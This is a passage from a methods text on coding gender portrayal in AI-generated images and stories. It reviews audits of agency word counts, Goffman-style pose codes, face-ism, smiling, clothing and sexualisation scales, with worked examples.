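Of the four kinds of prompt, occupations gave the most extreme results. Girrbach and colleagues point out that most earlier audits studied occupations, which are an unusually strong case. Someone who knew only those audits would overestimate how sharply the models separate women and men in ordinary life.

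The researchers also compared 365 of the occupations with the American workforce. Flux showed 86% of male-dominated jobs as more male than they are, and 61% of female-dominated jobs as more female. Stable Diffusion 3 Medium showed 82% of male-dominated jobs as more male, but 59% of female-dominated jobs as less female. The pattern in Flux looks like exaggerated stereotypes, while part of the pattern in Stable Diffusion 3 Medium seems to be a general tilt towards men.

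### What the discarded pictures could have shown

Removing images that show both women and men simplifies the arithmetic, because every remaining image shows only one gender, but it also removes the images with the most information about roles.

Suppose a model draws 100 pictures for "a person making dinner". Forty show a woman alone, 20 show a man alone, and 40 show a couple. A researcher who discards the couples will report that 67% of the remaining images show women, regardless of who cooks in the couples. If the woman is at the stove while the man sits at the table in 36 of the couples, women cook in 76 of the 100 pictures. If instead the man cooks in 36 couples and the woman in the other four, women cook in only 44.

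In the real study, the filters removed about 6% of the occupation images but 38% of the activity images, based on the published counts. Some of the removed images had no people or no clear gender, so the share lost because they showed mixed groups could be much smaller. Still, the activity set includes family meals, parties and childcare, where a model would be likely to put women and men together.

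A similar rule caused few problems for Vandewiele and colleagues, because they had asked for portraits of one person and few of their images showed a mixed group.

A better codebook for everyday scenes would use one row per person, as film researchers do, and add a column for what that person is doing. Coders could then record a woman at the stove and a man at the table separately. This takes more work, and coders would need a rule for which people to include in a picture of a crowded party.

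### Rank between two people

Some role codes apply only when there are at least two people. Goffman noticed that when a man and a woman did something together in print advertisements, the man usually directed. He called this function ranking. To code it, a coder would look for a shared task and then note who instructs and who follows.

In *The Male CEO and the Female Assistant*, Wan and Chang (2024) asked DALL-E 3, an OpenAI image model from 2023, for pictures of two people, one in a role that people associate with men and one in a role they associate with women. Human annotators recorded each figure's gender. The researchers also generated each role alone.

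The stereotype score is the percentage of figures that match the stereotype minus the percentage that don't. For example, DALL-E 3 scored −30 on male-stereotyped occupations when it drew one person at a time, because 35% of the figures were men and 65% were women.

| Role in the prompt | Men, when drawn alone | Men, when drawn in a pair |
|---|---|---|
| Male-stereotyped occupation | 35% | 75% |
| Female-stereotyped occupation | 25% | 28% |
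| Senior position | 36% | 60% |
| Junior position in the same field | 31% | 41% |

When DALL-E 3 drew people alone, most of the people in every kind of role were women. When it drew two people together, men filled three quarters of the male-stereotyped jobs, while women still filled most of the female-stereotyped ones. An auditor who tested only single portraits might have concluded that the model had overcorrected for stereotypes.

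The overall score is the average of the results for the two kinds of role, which equals the difference between their percentages of men. For occupations, it rose from 10 points when people were drawn alone to 47 when they were drawn in pairs. The score is a good measure of how strongly gender depends on role, but it doesn't measure how many women appear, so a model that drew every person as a woman would get a perfect score of zero.

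A CEO and an assistant differ in occupation as well as rank, although the paper's title suggests a finding about rank. The seniority test isolates rank better because it compares people in the same field, such as an accounting manager and an accounting assistant. In that test, the difference was 19 points when DALL-E 3 showed the two people together and 5 points when it showed them separately. DALL-E 3 therefore seemed to link men with authority, but much less strongly than the 47-point result implies. Wan and Chang generated only 216 images for this test, and newer models may behave differently.

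The researchers supplied the ranks in the prompt, so their results don't show whether the manager looked like a manager. To code that, a coder would have to look at who is speaking, who is taking notes and who has the bigger desk. She would also have to work out which figure is the assistant. If she assumes it is the woman, she adds the stereotype to the data herself. One safeguard is to identify the roles from objects and actions before coding gender.

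### Power and agency, one verb at a time

A character can have a junior job and still drive the story. Agency codes are meant to capture this by recording who makes decisions, who acts on them, and who is acted upon. A human coder can judge agency by reading the story, but that is slow for thousands of stories, so researchers often count words instead.

Sap, Prasetio and colleagues (2017) created an influential word list for films in *Connotation Frames of Power and Agency in Modern Films* by having crowd workers rate about 2,000 verbs for power and agency. According to the University of Washington's *Power and Agency in films*, the power rating captures the difference in authority between the person doing something and the person or thing acted on. The agency rating covers only the doer and measures how active the verb makes that person seem.

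*Measuring the Power and Agency of Movie Characters* (New, 2018) describes an analysis of 700 screenplays. For example, someone who "demands" has more power than someone who "implores", and someone who "gives" has more agency than someone who "accepts".

Those four verbs are enough to score two invented sentences:

- Nina demands the key and gives it to Paul.
- Paul implores Nina to wait and accepts the key.

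For simplicity, each verb counts on only one scale, as plus or minus one. "Demands" adds a point to Nina's power, and "gives" adds a point to her agency. "Implores" takes a point from Paul's power and adds one to Nina's, because he is begging her. "Accepts" takes a point from Paul's agency. Nina ends with +2 for power and +1 for agency, while Paul has −1 for each.

Adding up these scores for all the women and all the men in a set of scripts can reveal a difference that a simple test of who appears or speaks would miss. Sap and colleagues say their results differ from those of the Bechdel test, which asks only whether a film has two women who talk to each other about something other than a man.

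Other studies use dictionaries of words associated with agency, such as words for achievement and independence, or with communion, meaning warmth and connection to other people. They count how often these words occur per thousand words. The count describes the whole story unless the researcher adds a step that links each word to a character. Swapping Nina's and Paul's names in the two sentences would swap their power and agency scores but would not change a dictionary count.

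Huang, Vishnubhotla and Rudzicz (2024), in *The GPT-WritingPrompts Dataset*, did add that step. They compared about 97,000 stories that Reddit users and GPT-3.5 had written for the same prompts. Their software treated the most frequently mentioned character as the protagonist and collected the verbs and adjectives attached to that character. In both sets of stories, female protagonists had more words about appearance, fewer about intellect, and lower scores for being in control than male protagonists. GPT-3.5 is an old model, but the comparison shows that a gender gap in generated stories doesn't by itself mean that the model is more biased than human writers.

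### Bedtime stories for daughters and sons

*Once Upon a Bias* (Muthukumarana, Godaliyadda and colleagues, November 2026) is the largest recent study of this kind. The researchers asked 16 language models for a short bedtime story with a moral, using prompts that differed only in who was telling the story, which country the family came from, and whether the child was a daughter or a son. After removing refusals and failed outputs, they had 62,873 stories.

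Stories for sons had 34.9 agency words per thousand, compared with 32.1 in stories for daughters, a difference of 8.5% after adjusting for the other parts of the prompt. Stories for sons also had 6.7% fewer communion words (46.0 per thousand, compared with 49.3). They had 19% more words for assertiveness and 14% fewer for sociability.

These differences are consistent but small. The gap in agency words is about 0.4 words per 150-word story, or roughly two extra words in every five stories. No parent would notice it in a single story. But the gap was in the same direction for all 12 narrators and all 35 countries, and the balance between agency and communion shifted towards agency for sons in all 15 models with enough stories to analyse.

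The career result looks much larger, a 112% increase for sons. But it is based on only 320 career words in the whole collection, so we can infer little from it about a typical story.

The study also has several null results, which limit what its main finding can support. The narrator's gender made little difference to agency or communion. For instance, the gap between sons and daughters was much the same whether the narrator was a father or a mother. The clearest exception was sociability, where the gap was somewhat larger with male narrators.

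The researchers could also tell from a small Llama model's internal activity, with over 99% accuracy, whether the prompt mentioned a daughter or a son. They then replaced that activity with activity from the opposite prompt, at one of three depths in the network. This didn't change the agency or communion words reliably more than a random disturbance of the same size in any of the 12 comparisons. The experiment therefore didn't show that this activity caused the difference in vocabulary. The cause could lie elsewhere in the network, since the researchers changed the activity at only one position in the prompt.

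The most important null result is that counts of agency and ability words did not reliably match readers' judgments. Three people read 50 pairs of stories, each pair containing one for a daughter and one for a son. For agency, they judged which story had more initiative, independent decisions, persistence and influence over events, based on the whole story instead of individual words. Their judgments had a correlation of 0.25 with the difference in agency words, and the uncertainty range included zero. The correlation was 0.04 for ability but 0.67 for communion.

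The study is good evidence that models choose slightly different words for sons, but poor evidence that sons get more active heroes, because the agency count barely matched what readers meant by agency. The researchers also did not code the hero's gender. A story for a son may have a heroine, so a study comparing female and male characters would need to record this.

### What a word list misses

Some of the gap between words and judgments probably comes from active verbs that describe trivial acts. In "Rosa conquered the washing-up and seized a clean towel," a word list that rates "conquer" and "seize" highly would give Rosa a high agency score for doing the dishes. The occupation and household codes would reveal such errors, which is a good reason to use them alongside the agency count.

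Irony causes the reverse problem. If Rosa's brother says "You're in charge" while pocketing the car keys, a word count would code Rosa as having authority when she doesn't. Muthukumarana and colleagues excluded negated words, so "not brave" wouldn't count as brave, but sarcasm has no word like "not" to mark it.

Word counts also don't show how the plot turns out. Suppose a heroine plans, climbs and fights for most of a story, but a prince rescues her in the last line. She would have a high agency score and he would have a single verb, yet many readers would think the story was about the rescue.

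### Who solves the problem

The obvious remedy is to code the outcome directly, as Sojib, Hossain and colleagues (2026) did in *Despite her age, Margaret was eager to make a change*, another November 2026 study. The study was about age, but the same rule would work for gender. They generated 594 stories with Gemini 3 Flash, GPT-5 and Llama 3.1, on 22 everyday topics such as online banking and making friends. A third of the prompts asked for a story "for an older adult", a third "for a younger adult", and a third "for a person".

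Another language model, Claude Opus 5.5, coded each story for who resolved the central challenge. The options were the protagonist alone, mainly another person or institution, or both equally. The model also recorded whether anyone gave the protagonist substantial help, and whether the helper was younger, older or about the same age.

Younger protagonists solved their own problem in 57% of stories and older ones in 46%. The difference wasn't statistically significant, and almost all of it came from Llama's stories, where the figures were 64% and 33%. Gemini and GPT-5 showed practically no gap. Anyone applying the rule to women and men should report each model separately, because an average could suggest a weak bias in all three when only one is biased.

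The question about helpers gave a clearer result. A younger person helped the protagonist in 55% of the stories about older adults, but an older person helped in only 30% of those about younger adults. Help doesn't necessarily reduce agency, since a character can ask for advice and still make the decision. The researchers therefore needed both codes. They leave checking Claude's answers against human coders to future work.

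Even together, the two codes can miss a character's loss of control. Sojib and colleagues also read many of the stories themselves. In one, a daughter decides to renovate her father's home, telling him, "It's for your safety, Dad." A coder could record that she helped him and that the problem was solved, without recording that he had no say. A study of gender would need to code who makes the main decision separately from who carries it out and who benefits.

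## Coding pose, face and adornment

An AI model can draw a woman as a manager and still present her as something to look at. Role codes miss this because two managers with the same title and desk can differ in head position, gaze and how much of the picture their faces fill. Codes for visual ornamentation record these details. Most of these codes come from studies of advertisements and photographs made by many different people, and some do not work when a single model has drawn every picture.

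### Goffman's categories as coding rules

Goffman (1976), in *Gender Advertisements*, sorted newspaper and magazine pictures into sets, each showing one small behaviour, such as fingers that just brush an object. Döring and Pöschl (2006), in *Images of Men and Women in Mobile Phone Advertisements*, turned most of his categories into rules that a coder can apply:

| Category | What the coder looks for | People needed |
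|---|---|---|
| Relative size | The man is taller or takes up more space | A man and a woman |
| Feminine touch | Fingers trace, cradle or caress an object, or touch the person's own face, hair or clothes | One |
| Function ranking | The man directs a shared task | A man and a woman |
| Ritualisation of subordination | Sitting or lying down, tilting the head or body, leaning on someone, being held so as to restrict movement | One or more |
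| Licensed withdrawal | A broad smile or laugh, a hand over the face or mouth, a gaze that leaves the scene | One |

The code for touch excludes practical contact, so it applies to a woman who runs a fingertip along a phone but not to one who grips it to make a call. "Licensed withdrawal" means the character mentally drifts away from the situation, as if someone else will deal with it.

Kang (1997), whose work Döring and Pöschl summarise, added two categories. Body display records how much clothing a person wears, and independence and self-assertiveness records the coder's overall impression of a woman. Kang applied the categories to 252 advertisements from 1979 women's magazines and 252 from 1991. Only body display and licensed withdrawal changed significantly, and both became more common. The share of advertisements in which a woman looked away from the scene rose from 23% to 33%.

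Goffman picked pictures at will to illustrate themes he had already noticed, and he didn't count anything. He warned readers not to confuse exploring a pattern with proving it. His collection can suggest what to code, but it can't be used to estimate how common a pose is.

Döring and Pöschl coded 168 men and 120 women in German advertisements from 2001 to 2003. About two thirds of the women tilted their heads or bodies, compared with just over a third of the men. All 11 people who leaned on someone for support were women. But relative size showed no significant difference, and only one advertisement contained function ranking.

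In their table, a larger share of women than men looked away from the scene. Their paper reports the opposite, contrary to its hypothesis. The raw counts, 69 men and 67 women, are misleading because the sample contained 48 more men. At least 56% of the women looked away, compared with at most 48% of the men. Gaze was also the code on which the two coders agreed least, with a kappa (agreement corrected for chance) of 0.44, against an average of 0.76.

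Generated portraits usually show one person, so a coder can't use relative size or function ranking. The coder can still record touch, tilt and gaze, although badly drawn fingers may make it hard to tell whether a hand is gripping a cup or caressing it.

Goffman advised readers to imagine each picture with the sexes switched, because the switch makes a pose that looked natural seem odd. This test works better with an image model than it did with magazines, because a researcher can change "woman" to "man" in the prompt and compare a hundred pictures of each.

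### Measuring faces with numbers

Some differences in pose are small enough that measuring works better than sorting. In 1983 Archer and colleagues introduced an index for face-ism, the tendency of pictures to give men's faces more prominence than women's:

face-ism index = height of the face ÷ height of the visible body

Suppose a photograph shows an engineer from head to waist. Her face is 8 cm high and the visible part of her body, including her head, is 32 cm, so the index is 8 ÷ 32 = 0.25. If an editor crops the photograph at her shoulders, leaving 12 cm visible, the index rises to 8 ÷ 12 = 0.67. The index therefore measures how the photograph is framed. Researchers measure it because facial prominence can affect how competent a person seems.

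Head tilt, also called head canting, is the angle at which a head leans sideways. Coders usually record smiling as yes or no. Women tilt their heads more than men in paintings from the 14th century onwards, and they smile more than men in a century of American yearbook photographs.

Weinmann, Messingschlager and Appel (2026) tested all three on generated portraits in *Gender bias in text-to-image generative artificial intelligence*. They preregistered the study, recording their hypotheses and planned analyses in advance. They generated 1,344 images with DALL-E 3, Midjourney 6.1 and Stable Diffusion XL, half in early March 2025 and half four weeks later, to reduce the risk that a temporary fluctuation would skew the results. Every prompt began with "color portrait photograph of a".

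### Who counts as a competent person

For 576 of the images, the prompt ended in "person", "warm person" or "competent person". One author coded every face as a woman or a man. Another coded a fifth of them independently and agreed every time. In this table, each platform's percentages are based on 64 images per prompt, and the last row combines the three platforms:

| Images showing women | "Person" | "Warm person" | "Competent person" |
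|---|---|---|---|
| DALL-E 3 | 48% | 45% | 28% |
| Stable Diffusion XL | 88% | 81% | 0% |
| Midjourney 6.1 | 84% | 88% | 42% |
| All three | 73% | 71% | 23% |

When prompted for a "person", two platforms produced a large majority of women, and the third produced about half. Weinmann and colleagues had expected men to outnumber women, as they had in earlier audits of occupations. They suggest that the companies may have overcorrected for bias, or that the models associate colourful portraits with women. The study can't separate these explanations, because every prompt asked for a colour portrait.

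"Competent" reduced the number of women on all three platforms, and in Stable Diffusion the number fell from 56 out of 64 to none. "Warm" made no detectable difference, perhaps partly because the word is ambiguous. A model could respond to "warm person" with someone dressed for cold weather.

The researchers also couldn't use logistic regression to test whether the prompts affected the three platforms differently, because one cell contained no women. Logistic regression uses the logarithm of the odds, and the odds of a woman among Stable Diffusion's competent people were 0 ÷ 64. The logarithm of zero is minus infinity, so there is no finite estimate. The researchers then tried Firth's method, which adds a small penalty to keep such estimates finite, but that failed too.

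Zero cells are common with image models, as with the 3,000 nurses, none of them men, but rare in film research, where a large category almost always includes a few exceptions. Raw counts are often enough when a cell is zero. After seeing no women in 64 images, a researcher can be fairly confident that the true share for that prompt is below about 6%, and the difference between 56 and 0 is clear without a regression.

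### Faces, smiles and tilts

The other 768 images came from the prompts "man" and "woman", so nobody had to infer the requested gender from hair or clothes. Software located points on each face and used them to calculate facial prominence and head tilt.

The researchers redefined prominence as the area of the face divided by the area of the whole image, whereas Archer had compared the face with the body. The two measures usually agree, with a correlation of 0.87 in 30 images that the researchers measured by hand. But if a model draws the same full-length figure at half the height, Archer's index stays the same while the face's share of the image falls to a quarter of what it was. The new figures therefore can't be compared directly with those from older studies of photographs.

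Men's faces filled 13% of the image on average and women's filled 10%. These averages differed by about two thirds of a standard deviation (effect size *d* = 0.66). In a random pairing of one man's portrait with one woman's, the man's face would fill more of the image about 68% of the time.

Women's heads tilted by 7.7 degrees on average and men's by 5.6. Here *d* was 0.35, so a random woman would have the greater tilt about 60% of the time. Neither difference appeared on every platform:

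| | DALL-E 3 | Stable Diffusion XL | Midjourney 6.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men's faces more prominent | Yes, the largest gap | No | Yes |
| Women's heads tilted more | Yes, the largest gap | Slightly | No |
| Women's smiles more intense | Yes | Yes | Too few smiles to test |

An average over the three platforms summarizes these results poorly, because Midjourney's images show no reliable gender difference in head tilt and Stable Diffusion's show none in facial prominence.

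Weinmann and colleagues note that Stable Diffusion seemed to interpret "portrait" narrowly, while the other two platforms also produced views that included more of the body. If a model crops nearly everyone close to the face, the framing has little room to differ by gender, so Stable Diffusion's result for faces doesn't necessarily mean that it treats women and men equally. A prompt that calls for a wider view, such as "a woman standing in a workshop", might reveal a gap.

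The exclusion rule may also have affected the Midjourney results. The researchers replaced 59 Midjourney portraits in which the face was missing or covered, or the head was turned so far that only one eye was visible. The rule was reasonable because the software needs a visible face. But turning away from the viewer is close to what Goffman meant by withdrawal, so the rule removed some of the pictures most likely to show it. A human coder could have recorded "face turned away" in the data before discarding the picture.

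### When everyone smiles

The plan was to code each face as smiling or not smiling and compare women with men. All 258 DALL-E 3 faces smiled, as did 249 of 256 (97.3%) from Stable Diffusion, but only two of 256 (0.8%) from Midjourney did. The combined rate of 66% does not describe any of the three platforms, because smiling barely varied within each one.

A yes/no code can reveal a gender difference only if some characters get each answer. With equal numbers of women and men, the largest possible gap between them is twice the share of the rarer answer. For smiling, that maximum is zero for DALL-E 3, 1.6 percentage points for Midjourney and 5.5 for Stable Diffusion. The published counts suggest that all seven unsmiling faces from Stable Diffusion were men, so the gap looked negligible even though it was as large as it could be.

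Photographs of people rarely cause this problem. A sample from magazines or yearbooks reflects the choices of many photographers and sitters on different occasions, so some people smile and others don't. A sample from a model contains hundreds of responses by one system to the same prompt. If that system has a house style for portraits, the style determines features such as smiling for every character, and gender can only affect details within that style.

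Weinmann and colleagues therefore replaced the yes/no code with lip curvature, which earlier researchers had validated on yearbook photographs. Lip curvature is calculated by drawing a triangle between the two corners of the mouth and a point midway between the lips, then averaging the angles at the corners. A wider smile usually lowers the middle point relative to the corners, which makes the angles larger. Weinmann and colleagues applied the measure to the smiling faces generated by DALL-E 3 and Stable Diffusion.

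Women's smiles averaged 16.6 degrees and men's 14.0. In a mouth 60 pixels wide, that is a difference of about one and a half pixels in the depth of the curve. But because the smiles varied so little, the gap is about 0.8 standard deviations, which is larger than the standardized gap for facial prominence. The study didn't test whether viewers notice the difference.

The researchers acknowledge that they chose the new measure after seeing the data. This makes the smile result weaker evidence than the results for faces and tilt, whose measures didn't have to change. A pilot with twenty or thirty images per platform would probably have revealed the problem in time to preregister a graded scale.

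The pilot has to use the same prompts as the study, because a model's house style can depend on the prompt. In *The Digital Mirror*, Leppälampi, Hyrynsalmi and Vanhala (2025) asked DALL-E 3 for images of workers, such as "An image of a speech therapist". In the usable pictures, 67% of the 39 women smiled, compared with 28% of the 272 men. They generated their images through ChatGPT in 2024, while Weinmann and colleagues used Microsoft Bing a year later, so the prompt may not be the only reason the two studies' results differ. It is still a plausible reason, because people are more likely to smile in a portrait than in a picture of them at work.

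Leppälampi and colleagues coded facial expressions as toothy smile, smile, neutral, focused or serious. They also checked whether women smiled more only because the models put them in caring jobs. In occupations where most Finnish workers are women, 72% of DALL-E 3's women and 40% of its men smiled. Limiting the comparison to these occupations reduced the gap from 39 points to 32, so the choice of jobs seems to explain only a small part of it.

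### A codebook for women only

Döring and colleagues designed their 2026 codebook for informational pictures, such as those in news and health education. Two trained coders tested it on 60 images from a study of menstruation-related pictures, which came from 15 image generators. Their agreement scores use Gwet's AC1, another chance-corrected coefficient, in which 1 is perfect:

| Part of the codebook | Variable | Agreement |
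|---|---|---|
| Flaws | Visual errors | 0.86 |
| Flaws | Errors in text | 0.96 |
| Who appears | Gender | 0.88 |
| Who appears | Age | 0.88 |
| Who appears | Skin tone | 0.87 |
| Who appears | Body type | 0.90 |
| How women appear | Sexualised appearance | 0.93 |
| How women appear | Smiling | 0.86 |
| How women appear | Long hair | 0.96 |
| How women appear | Dress or skirt | 1.00 |

The codebook also has a variable for refused requests. The coders agreed most easily on things with a clear outline, such as a skirt, and less easily on smiles. All the agreement values are high, but they come from pictures on one topic, so coders working with crowd scenes or fantasy art would need to test the codes again.

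The four codes for how women appear don't apply to men. Coding only the women saves time, and someone choosing pictures for a brochure may reasonably want to know how many of the women look sexualised, whatever the men look like.

Results for women are easy to misread unless men are coded the same way. Weinmann and colleagues found that every woman and every man on DALL-E 3 smiled, while almost no woman on Midjourney did. The women differed because the two generators have different house styles. If the researchers had coded smiling only for women, they might have concluded that DALL-E 3 was extremely stereotyped and Midjourney wasn't.

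Lindner (2004), an older study that Döring and Pöschl discuss, has the same weakness. Lindner coded only the women in 1,374 advertisements from 1955 to 2002. The results are good evidence of how portrayals of women changed, but they can't establish that a pose was more typical of women than of men.

Coding only women also hides how models idealise men. Leppälampi and colleagues noticed that many of DALL-E 3's men had chiselled jaws and thick eyebrows. Researchers who record nothing about men would miss such features and treat men as a neutral background. They can avoid this by applying every code to everyone and adding a few that describe conventional masculinity, such as a beard, a suit or folded arms. The code for dresses will mostly be zero for men, but researchers need those zeros to compare women with men.

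### What women and men wear

*Auditing Gender Presentation Differences in Text-to-Image Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) introduced a measure that compares how women and men are dressed. The researchers specified gender in the prompt so that they did not have to guess it from appearance. They asked for "a woman riding a bike" and "a man riding a bike", and did the same for 15 other scenes. Crowd workers then recorded whether each picture showed a person wearing any of 15 items, including boots, a dress, a tie and a hat.

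For each item, the researchers subtracted the share of men's pictures containing it from the share of women's. The average size of these differences, ignoring plus and minus signs, is the model's overall score. Here is an invented example with four items:

| Item | "A woman" | "A man" | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dress | 20% | 0% | +20 |
| Suit | 5% | 25% | −20 |
| Jeans | 30% | 26% | +4 |
| Hat | 10% | 10% | 0 |

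The score is (20 + 20 + 4 + 0) ÷ 4 = 11 points, or 0.11.

The study covers three models from 2022, so its results are historical. Dresses and skirts were more common in images prompted with "a woman", while suits, shirts and slacks were more common with "a man". Jeans were more common with women in DALL-E 2 but with men in Stable Diffusion, so coding jeans as masculine in advance would have been wrong for DALL-E 2.

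CogView2, an open model that produced poor images, had the lowest score, 0.02. The crowd workers recognised fewer clothes in its images, which limited the differences they could record. A low score can therefore mean either that a model's images show women and men in similar clothes or that the clothes are hard to recognise. Some workers also counted T-shirts as shirts while others didn't, so even clothing needs written definitions.

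Zhang and colleagues call their results "differences" rather than "bias". They had no figures for what women and men wear in real life, and they didn't assume that both should wear each item equally often.

### Hair, make-up and beauty

Hair and cosmetics are harder to interpret than clothes, and there is less evidence about them. *My Kind of Woman* (2024), a study of faces from Stable Diffusion, blended many faces into composites and found that the women's composites showed make-up whether the prompts had asked for attractive or unattractive people. Black women rarely appeared without it in either case. Leppälampi and colleagues say that Ideogram, another image generator, gave older women more earrings, necklaces, visible make-up and curled hair than younger ones, but they don't report counts. They did count grey hair, which appeared on 29% of Ideogram's men and 3% of its women.

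*Generative AI Produces and Transmits Beauty Bias* (2026) compared faces from 27 image generators with photographs, using automated scores and human raters, and found the generated faces generally more attractive. A generated face had about a 23% chance of getting a higher automated score than the median professional fashion model. *Aesthetics as Structural Harm* (2026), a study of two versions of Stable Diffusion, describes femininity as "increasingly subject to aesthetic optimization".

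A yes/no code for attractiveness would therefore have the same problem as the code for smiling. The safeguard that León González and colleagues used for animated films relied mainly on other characters' admiration, so it doesn't work for portraits that show a woman alone.

### Is long hair a stereotype?

Döring and colleagues count long hair and dresses as stereotyped presentation. Goffman's categories leave out such features and concern behaviour. He wrote that hairstyle, facial decoration and clothing distinguish women from men in American advertisements much as they do in everyday life in Western countries. A researcher who follows him would treat hair and cosmetics as signals of gender rather than as stereotypes, because a model has to include such signals in some form when a user asks for a woman.

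An image generated from the prompt "a woman engineer" has to show that the engineer is a woman, but a hard hat, safety glasses and loose overalls hide most of the usual cues. If the model draws her with short hair and no make-up, many viewers will see a man and conclude that the model did not follow the prompt. On this view, a codebook that penalises long hair penalises the model for doing what the user wanted.

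The opposing argument is that a user who asks for a woman hasn't asked for long hair. Many women with short hair are recognisable as women, including in photographs of building sites. If 95 of 100 generated women engineers have long hair, the model has reduced a varied group to one type. Signalling gender also doesn't require long hair, lipstick, earrings and a fitted jacket all at once.

Both arguments are reasonable, and a count of long hair can't decide between them. A better test compares several prompts and includes features that have nothing to do with recognising gender. These numbers are invented:

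| Per 100 images | "An engineer" | "A man engineer" | "A woman engineer" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long hair | 6 | 2 | 95 |
| Visible make-up | 4 | 0 | 70 |
| Hard hat | 75 | 77 | 40 |
| Holding a tool or a plan | 60 | 61 | 25 |

The two sides would still disagree about the hair and probably the make-up, and might even disagree about the hard hats, since taking one off reveals the hair. The last row is much harder to defend as a signal of gender. A spanner doesn't hide anyone's gender, so a model that leaves it out for women just makes them look less like engineers.

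Zhang and colleagues ran a small version of this test with 20 images per prompt. They compared "a lawyer" with "a female lawyer" and "a male lawyer" on four items: suits, shirts, ties and glasses. On average, the female lawyers differed from the unspecified lawyers by 35 points per item, while the male lawyers differed by 13. Part of that gap came from ties, which a defender could call an ordinary difference in dress. But the female lawyers also wore glasses less often, and glasses don't make a woman harder to recognise as a woman.

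Another test is to request an exception to the stereotype, such as "a woman engineer with short hair and no make-up", and check whether the image matches the request and whether coders still see a woman. If both are true, long hair wasn't necessary to signal her gender. If the model draws long hair anyway, the output contradicts the request and can't be defended as merely following it. The 2022 models often failed such requests. All three had difficulty putting a man in a dress, and two had difficulty giving a woman a tie.

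Some evidence suggests that models also express gender outside the face and hair. Riccio, Doh and colleagues (2026), in *Gender Artifacts from Art History to Text-to-Image Generation*, covered the people in paintings with blocks, or shrank whole paintings to a few pixels, and had a classifier guess whether the subject was male or female. For Neoclassical paintings, it scored about 64% on the covered versions and 70% on the shrunken ones, where chance is 50%. When two image models redrew the paintings from written descriptions, the scores for shrunken pictures rose in most styles, so gender had affected the colours and overall layout. Coders may therefore still find plenty of gendered presentation with a codebook that excludes hair and make-up. However, the result doesn't prove that viewers could identify gender without those cues, because a classifier can use patterns that people never notice.

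It is most practical to record hair, make-up, jewellery and clothing separately for every character, and to leave the word "stereotype" out of the codes. The researcher can then interpret the counts without having built her conclusion into them. When the prompt names a gender, long hair alone is weak evidence of stereotyping. Near-uniform hair across characters, several feminine markers on the same character, or the loss of work equipment is much stronger evidence.

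Results from prompts that don't name a gender need more caution. If the prompt is just "an engineer", coders have to judge gender from the picture, and long hair is one of the main cues they will use. Suppose a model draws 20 women engineers, ten with long hair and ten with short, and the coders mistake eight of the short-haired women for men. They will report 12 women, ten of whom (83%) have long hair, although only half of the original 20 did.

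## Coding sexualisation when filters decide what can be seen

Coders can usually agree on whether a character has long hair or wears a skirt. Sexualisation, which means presenting a character chiefly through sexual appeal, is harder to agree on because it depends on several details at once. With generated characters, a researcher may also never see the images that matter most to her count, because many image services refuse requests or withhold pictures that their filters class as sexual.

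### One judgement or many points

The simplest code is a yes/no question, such as whether a woman appears sexualised, which Döring and colleagues use. It is quick to apply, but "yes" covers everything from a tight dress to near-nudity, so the counts can't show how strongly a picture sexualises someone.

*Equal Opportunity Objectification* (Hatton and Trautner, 2011) instead used a points scale to score about 1,000 images of people on *Rolling Stone* covers from 1967 to 2009. According to the University at Buffalo, where both researchers worked, the scale had 11 variables. Clothing could add up to five points, with one for slightly revealing clothes, four for swimwear or lingerie, and five for nudity. The researchers explain on The Society Pages, a sociology site, that models also received points for parted lips, lying down, or sexually explicit text about them. The total determined whether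 an image was classed as non-sexualised, sexualised or hypersexualised.

Suppose a generated picture shows a woman lying on a sofa in a low-cut dress, with her lips parted and a hand on her thigh. This shortened scale keeps the *Rolling Stone* points for clothing, but the other points are invented:

| Cue | Possible points | This picture |
|---|---|---|
| Revealing clothes | 0–5 | 2 |
| Pose | 0–2 | 2 |
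| Touching herself or someone else | 0–2 | 1 |
| Parted lips | 0–1 | 1 |
| Sexual text | 0–2 | 0 |
| Total | 0–12 | 6 |

If the researcher calls three to seven points "sexualised" and eight or more "hypersexualised", the woman on the sofa is sexualised. So is a woman standing beside a swimming pool in an ordinary swimsuit, because swimwear alone scores four points. Many coders would answer "no" for the swimmer if asked only the yes/no question. A codebook for generated pictures therefore needs a rule for clothes that suit the setting. Most generated portraits have no text, so their totals aren't directly comparable with those of magazine covers.

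The extra categories can reveal a difference that a yes/no code would miss. In the magazine's early years, 11% of the men and 44% of the women were sexualised. PBS (2013) reports that women were also much more likely than men to be hypersexualised, and quotes Hatton as saying that the intensity of sexualisation had also increased.

### What a still picture leaves out

*Measuring Sexual Double Standards in Sitcoms* (Maas, van Oosten and colleagues, 2025) examines whether comedies portray men's sexuality with approval and women's with disapproval. Its codebook has 17 items, including who makes the first move, who brags, who makes sexual remarks, and whether a character wants sex for intimacy, pleasure or status. For each item, coders also recorded any good or bad consequence that clearly followed from what the character had done. They applied the codebook to 1,889 speaking characters in 120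 episodes of eight American sitcoms, including *Friends* and *The Office*.

The published counts work out at about 30 sexual remarks or jokes per 100 male characters and 20 per 100 female characters. Sexual acts, which included kissing and hugging, were more common among women, at about 20 per 100 compared with 13 per 100 men. Consequences were largely equal, but first moves ended badly 17 out of 72 times when men made them and three out of 42 times when women did. This is the opposite of what we would expect from a double standard, although the numbers are small.

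A picture of a woman in lingerie doesn't show whether she chose the clothes, whom she wants to impress, or whether anyone will shame her for it. Even with whole episodes to watch, the sitcom coders found a stated motive for wanting sex only 29 times. A coder who describes a generated woman as "trying to seduce the viewer" is guessing at her motive, so codes for still images should record only what is visible. Generated stories can show motives and consequences, so the sitcom codebook suits them much better.

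### Rating "beautiful" and "ugly" prompts

Dinkar, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Erasing 'Ugly' from the Internet*, used ratings instead of a list of cues. They had GPT-4 suggest positive, negative and neutral adjectives for features such as hair (including "silky", "frizzy" and "wavy"), skin and body type. They attached the descriptions to "man", "woman" or "non-binary person", which produced 1,496 prompts.

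The researchers gave each prompt to two open models, Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large and F-Lite, the second of which was trained on images marked as safe for work. Each model generated one image from the prompt as written and one from a longer version written by a language model, for a total of 5,984 images. The researchers selected 300 prompts, balanced by gender and type of adjective, and had people rate all four images from each.

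The 60 raters were young women and non-binary people in Britain who used social media. Three of them rated each image for nudity or sexualisation, from 1 (safe for work) to 6 (not safe for work). About 22% of the ratings were 4 or higher. Dinkar and colleagues describe this 22% as explicit content, but that is probably too strong, since a suggestive pose in full clothing could also be rated 4. F-Lite's images scored no lower than Stable Diffusion's, so training on supposedly safe pictures was not enough to prevent sexualised output.

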